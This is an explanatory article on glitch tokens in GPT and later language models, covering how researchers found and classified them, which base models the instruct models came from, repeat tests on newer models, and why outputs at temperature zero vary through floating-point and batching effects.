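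The additional training did change how the probability was spread. code-davinci-002 split it between the two words, while each instruct model put almost all of it on one. According to janus, text-davinci-002 often gives extremely low probabilities to everything but its first choice, so its tiny figure for "dist" is not evidence of a particular bias against "distribute". A commenter who worded the request differently got "disperse" from text-davinci-003, so the choice of word was not completely fixed.

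janus tried to match other instruct models to their base models in the same way, by finding a token that the instruct model favored and checking whether any base model gave it an unusually high probability:

| Instruct model | Favored token | Highest base model | Second-highest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | "Go" (11.9%) | curie, 2.79% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" (65.2%) | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% |
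| text-ada-001 | "Re" (24.4%) | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc" (67.2%) | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" (22.8%) | babbage, 0.07% | davinci, 0.06% |

The match for text-curie-001 is clear. janus also accepted matches for text-babbage-001 and text-ada-001, but for text-ada-001, ada's lead over davinci is small enough to be chance. janus found no matching base model for text-davinci-001 or davinci-instruct-beta. Yet for text-davinci-001, babbage leads the runner-up by about the same ratio as in the accepted match for text-babbage-001, so the method needs a better criterion than which base model comes first. A commenter said someone would have to measure how often the method gives false matches, using models whose origins are known.

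None of the base models janus tested matched davinci-instruct-beta, the model that produced the most famous completions, so its insults and deities can't be traced to a base model as "distribute" can. Its base model may not have been among those tested, or the additional training may have changed its response to the token.

A reader was surprised to find that the chat assistant on the search engine you.com also repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". A shared vocabulary alone would not explain this, since davinci has the same token but doesn't produce the word. By janus's reasoning, the assistant was probably running on a relative of ChatGPT.

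### Repeat tests on later models

GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month after patching ChatGPT, still made substitutions. Willison reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 returned "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when told to repeat " davidjl". This token probably comes from the username of the most active member of r/counting, with 163,477 posts. GPT-4 returned letters, some of them from the name itself, which is some evidence against the idea that the tokens of prolific counters generally turned into numbers.

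The DeepSeek catalog that Willison linked to in January 2025 is the closest later counterpart to the original search. Its compiler removed Chinese and undecodable tokens from the vocabulary and gave each of the remaining 70,698 to DeepSeek-V3 twice, with two slightly different repeat prompts. Much of what came back would have looked familiar to ChatGPT users two years earlier:

- The model completed fragments, turning "CHANTABILITY" into "MERCHANTABILITY".
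- It repeated "FullEDMFunc" as "FullMoon" or "FullMesh", keeping the beginning and replacing the shorter glitch token "EDMFunc".
- For a few tokens, such as "kinadul", it wrote a word that suited the context, wrote nothing, or copied the previous word.

The last group behaves much like "Mechdragon" and "龍喚士" in ChatGPT. The catalog contains no insults or ominous sentences like those of davinci-instruct-beta.

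DeepSeek-R1, which is built on V3 and writes out its reasoning before it answers, failed in a new way. It sometimes treated " Nameeee" as the special token that marks the end of its reasoning, which cut the reasoning short and made the response confused. When the prompt was just one of several other glitch tokens, R1 might answer a specific arithmetic question that wasn't in the prompt.

There are fewer repeat tests on recent GPT models, and they cover only a handful of strings. In September 2025, GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a southern Indian language written in a different script. In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini could not spell "CHKERRQ", the name of a function in the programming language C. When asked for a poem containing it, the model wrote a rather creepy one about the word "terminate".

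In 2026, Tang and colleagues tested the complete vocabularies of ten open models and found that each failed to repeat between 6.8% and 9.6% of its tokens. For example, deepseek-vl2 failed on 11,126 of 129,280 tokens (8.6%). These rates are much higher than any reported for GPT-3, but they don't show that newer models are worse, because Tang and colleagues required a byte-for-byte match, whereas the discoverers had ignored differences in capitalization and quotation marks.

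## How the responses were sorted and recorded, and why some changed between runs

Rumbelow and Watkins came across the first glitch tokens by chance, then searched the whole vocabulary to see how many more there were. Software did most of the sorting, but the final division was a matter of judgment.

### The search through the vocabulary

The researchers prompted davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens at temperature zero. They then used pattern matching to compare the completions with the tokens, ignoring quotation marks and capitalization. The model repeated the vast majority without trouble, though it sometimes spelled a string out with hyphens, and a few thousand suspected glitch tokens remained.

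In the second stage, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the suspect tokens into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to repeat each list as accurately as possible. They dismissed the tokens it repeated correctly, which left 374.

They divided these tokens by hand into 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused" ones. Most of the merely confused tokens are pieces of familiar words that rarely stand alone. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics". It easily wrote such a piece inside a word, but it was very hard to get it to write the piece by itself. The truly weird tokens made ChatGPT stall or return something unrelated, or made davinci-instruct-beta produce something insulting, sinister or bizarre. Rumbelow and Watkins call this working definition "somewhat fuzzy".

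The definition also creates a selection effect. Sinister completions are to be expected from truly weird tokens, because producing one was among the grounds for calling a token truly weird. The search also missed any token that confused only one of the models, because a token had to fail with both to be included in the 374.

A commenter under the first post ran a small independent check, using a script that sent tokens one at a time to text-curie-001, a smaller instruct model, and recorded every failure. The commenter reported "herical" and "oreAnd" as tokens outside the discoverers' original cluster. Both are on the list of 241, so they caused trouble in both searches.

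### Why the list grew to 141

The first post originally listed the 133 truly weird tokens, and more were soon added. The search had missed "uyomi", which turned up in a screenshot by Kory Mathewson, a DeepMind researcher who apparently didn't realize that it was a glitch token. " Leilan" and "aterasu" had previously been listed as merely confused. The discoverers moved "aterasu", the end of "Amaterasu", after tracing a group of tokens to Puzzle & Dragons. These and a few other additions brought the list to 141.

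The third post uses a list of 140. It doesn't explain the difference of one, but it says that there are degrees of glitchiness and that it's hard to know where to draw the line. For example, the Chinese character "天" ("sky") was on the list, yet ChatGPT repeated it and explained its meaning. davinci-instruct-beta returned "Tiān", its pronunciation in Roman letters. For a Cyrillic "к", the same model returned a Roman "k". Both of davinci-instruct-beta's answers fail the test, but they are very close to the requested string.

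Since the list kept changing, different experiments covered different numbers of tokens:

| Tokens | What the number refers to |
|---|---|
| 73 | the first set, whose completions the discoverers published |
| about 80 | the graph of glitch tokens returned for other glitch tokens |
| 85 | the pattern test on GPT-2 and GPT-J |
| 133 | the truly weird tokens in the first post as it originally appeared |
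| 141 | the same list after the additions |
| 140 | the list in the third post |
| 124 | Watkins's later spelling experiment |

### A reader's sort on text-davinci-003

Another commenter suspected that many tokens on the list were normal and tested them on text-davinci-003, skipping those that begin with a space. Each prompt contained only the token, written five times with spaces between and no quotation marks, and the temperature was 0.7. A response counted as normal if it repeated the token or gave an understandable definition, even a wrong one.

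Most of the tokens passed by this standard. "TPPStreamerBot" led to a definition of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, although "TPP" here stands for *Twitch Plays Pokémon*. "InstoreAndOnline" led to a definition of an institute, and davinci-instruct-beta also replaced the token with "Institute". Only "龍喚士", "龍契士", "Mechdragon" and "ertodd" ended up under "truly anomalous behavior".

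The missing quotation marks probably explain much of this. In the comments under the second post, Watkins pointed out that "rawdownload" is a single token directly after a quotation mark, but that after a space the tokenizer splits it into " raw" and "download". In a prompt that repeats the string five times, the last four copies would therefore consist of ordinary tokens. "ertodd" stays whole after a space, and " Mechdragon" is a glitch token that includes the space, so in both cases the model received the glitch token several times. The sort therefore partly reflected which strings stay whole after a space, and it doesn't show that the other tokens were harmless. Watkins replied that davinci-instruct-beta at temperature zero would show far more anomalies.

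### The spreadsheet, the families and the graph

Rumbelow and Watkins published a spreadsheet and a document of results for the first 73 tokens so that others could reproduce the more extraordinary completions. These records are more useful than the short lists of examples in the first post because they show which prompts produced which completions, but they cover only about half of the final list of tokens.

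The second post also sorts tokens into 14 nested families, in which shorter glitch tokens sit inside longer ones. Square brackets mark the shorter tokens:

| Family | Glitch tokens in it |
|---|---|
| Solid[GoldMagikarp] | " SolidGoldMagikarp", "GoldMagikarp" |
| [[ externalTo]EVA]Only | " externalTo", " externalToEVA", " externalToEVAOnly" |
| [ The[Nitrome]]Fan | "Nitrome", " TheNitrome", " TheNitromeFan" |
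| [rawdownload][clone[embed[reportprint]]] | "rawdownload", "reportprint", "embedreportprint", "cloneembedreportprint" and the whole string |

The families help explain some strange completions. davinci-instruct-beta returned completions such as "TPP newcom" for "TPPStreamerBot" and "buyable newcom" for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". Each of these tokens has an ordinary beginning ("TPP" or "Buyable") followed by another glitch token ("StreamerBot" or "InstoreAndOnline"). The model seems to have reproduced the beginning and replaced the inner glitch token with "newcom", a fragment it often produced. ChatGPT's truncations also stopped where the inner glitch token began.

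The graph records every case in which davinci-instruct-beta, when asked for one of the first 80 or so glitch tokens, returned another. The links aren't symmetrical. For example, "龍喚士" could lead to " Dragonbound", but " Dragonbound" always led to "Deity". The graph is also unweighted, so a link that occurred once looks the same as one that occurred every time. Watkins later said he was building a weighted version. Rumbelow and Watkins expected that a graph of the full list would need only a few more tokens but many more links, especially to "SpaceEngineers" and "?????-?????-".

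A reader asked text-davinci-003, at temperature zero, for words associated with each known glitch token, and put the answers in a public spreadsheet. " SolidGoldMagikarp" produced "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide, Spread", so the association with distributing things was not limited to prompts that asked the model to repeat the token. " gmaxwell" produced words about Bitcoin. The model linked " attRot", a variable name from the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, to mythology. The collection is unusually consistent because it used one prompt, one model and one setting, but it has no ordinary strings for comparison.

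### What the third post adds

The third post is mostly about where the names came from, but it also reports some model behavior. One family of tokens consists of strings of various lengths in which "Ã" and "Â" alternate. Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat such strings, with lengths from 2 to 32 characters, and it failed every time. Two of the completions were "Hello, my name is Steve", which the model had already produced for "ForgeModLoader". A commenter noted that Steve is the default character in Minecraft, and "ForgeModLoader" comes from software for modifying that game. This explains the "ForgeModLoader" completion well, but not the same completion for the accented letters.

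ChatGPT sometimes treated "DevOnline" as an octopus or a spider, whereas davinci-instruct-beta returned "dog". Before the patch in February 2023, ChatGPT consistently described " Leilan" as a moon goddess, although in the game she is a fire dragon and warrior. The third post suggests that the model confused her with the goddess Ishtar because of Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria, but this is speculation.

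### A later classification

In April 2024, *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) reported a more formal classification, based on tests of seven models, including text-davinci-003. Li and colleagues asked each model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters, and counted any failure as a glitch, which gave them 7,895 glitch tokens. Three of the researchers classified the responses separately and then agreed on five symptoms. In text-davinci-003's failed repetitions, random characters made up 53.2%, repetition of the question 24.4%, spelling mistakes 12.8% and "hallucinatory completions" 9.7%. The fifth symptom, "incapability", resembles evasion, but it never occurred in this model, possibly because the prompt already contained the start of a willing answer ("Of course! Here is the repeated string"). The paper gives the share of each symptom, which the LessWrong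 posts do not, but it has no category for insults, deities or security messages. Li and colleagues do report that text-davinci-003 answered a string of question marks with "You're a fucking idiot." Rumbelow and Watkins had received exactly this sentence from davinci-instruct-beta, so Li and colleagues either replicated the response or carried the example over from the earlier work.

### Why answers changed at temperature zero

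Temperature zero did not guarantee the same answer each time. The first token to show this was "StreamerBot", for which the same prompt produced both an insult and an evasion. The clearest case is " guiActiveUn", which produced "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often.

Temperature zero removes the random choice between tokens, but it also makes the result depend on very small differences. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the usual formula for the probability of token $i$, where $y_i$ is the score the model computes for it and $T$ is the temperature:

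$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

For two tokens $a$ and $b$, the ratio of the probabilities is therefore

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{(y_a-y_b)/T}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit if $y_a$ is even slightly larger than $y_b$, so the model always selects the token with the higher score. If a small numerical error reverses the order of the two scores, the model selects the other token instead.

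The two sentences about the robot and the banana are identical up to the third word, which is "not" in one and "a" in the other. Suppose these words are nearly tied, and an error raises the probability of "a" by 1% of its value in the second run. The probabilities here are invented, since Rumbelow and Watkins did not publish the real ones:

| Run | "not" | "a" | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.1% | 30.0% | You are not a robot. |
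| Second | 30.1% | 30.3% | You are a banana. |

Once the model has written "You are a", it computes the next word from a different text, and "robot" may no longer be the most probable ending. So a difference of a fraction of a percentage point at one word is enough to produce two unrelated sentences.

Two tokens can be nearly tied. In janus's measurements for " SolidGoldMagikarp", code-davinci-002 gave "dis" a probability of 32.04% and "dist" 32.74%. Relative errors of 1% in opposite directions could bring these to 32.36% and 32.41%. With an ordinary string, the correct token usually leads by too much for errors of this size to change the result.

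Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that a glitch token can lead a model to give several continuations almost equal scores, so that floating-point errors determine which one it outputs. This would also explain why some answers were stable. In janus's test, text-davinci-003 put almost all its probability on "dist", whereas davinci-instruct-beta gave no continuation such a high probability.

Floating-point numbers are the format in which computers store most non-whole numbers. They have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each step, and the order of the steps can affect the result. A summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example:

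$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change the huge number and disappears.

A commenter under the first post replied that the probabilities of likely tokens also varied by about 1% between calls on ordinary prompts. Glitch tokens may therefore only make a common error visible. Another reader asked why the same calculation would give different results, since a computer should round the same way each time. Others answered that the order of the additions could change, and one wrote that a different batch size often changed that order.

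Two and a half years later, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab reached the same conclusion as the commenter, with much more evidence. The main cause is the server's changing load. To save time, a server processes requests together in groups called batches. When more people use the service, the batches get larger, and the software may divide the sums differently. The same prompt then produces slightly different scores, both on graphics chips and on other kinds of chips. The common explanation had been that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. But in a language model's usual calculations, as Willison (2025) quotes from the post, there is "usually not a single atomic add", the operation that would make the finishing order matter.

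Measurements by Atil and colleagues fit this account. They ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions at temperature zero, and none gave repeatable accuracy on all eight. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the same text all ten times for 82.7% of the questions on public relations, but for only 5.6% of those about humorous changes to band and film names. When the researchers ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines, without the optimizations that commercial services use, its answers did not vary.

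The batch explanation remains the most likely one for the banana response, although nobody tested it on davinci-instruct-beta and OpenAI has not described how it served the model in early 2023. It does not explain why ChatGPT's answers for " Smartstocks" changed, because OpenAI was altering ChatGPT at the time.

### How reliable the records are

The unstable answers make the published examples harder to interpret. Rumbelow and Watkins note that the invented spellings they list for a token may come from several wordings of the prompt or from repeated runs of the same one. The first post doesn't show whether "S-A-N-M-A-K-E-R-E" and "S-A-N-K-A-N-D-A-R-A", for example, came from one prompt or two.

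The number of runs was also small. With 133 tokens and twelve templates there are 1,596 prompts, and Rumbelow and Watkins say they rarely regenerated a completion more than 15 times. If the runs were independent, a completion with a 10% chance would fail to appear in 15 runs about a fifth of the time:

$$0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$$

For the same reason, "about equally often" is a rough description. Fifteen runs could easily split about evenly even if one answer were somewhat more likely.

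Small slips in the prompts, like the stray quotation mark beside "龍喚士", matter more here than they would elsewhere. The published list of templates contained six duplicates until a reader noticed. Watkins explained that these templates were supposed to differ in whether they used single or double quotation marks, which often led to entirely different completions. The first post gives "ignty" the number 15358, while the full list in the second gives 17224, but that error is harmless because anyone can look the token up.

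OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3 models, so nobody outside the company can check the completions against them. The replacement it recommended, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, is a different model, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists its shutdown date as September 28, 2026. The vocabulary search can't be repeated either, because its second stage relied on the January 2023 version of ChatGPT.
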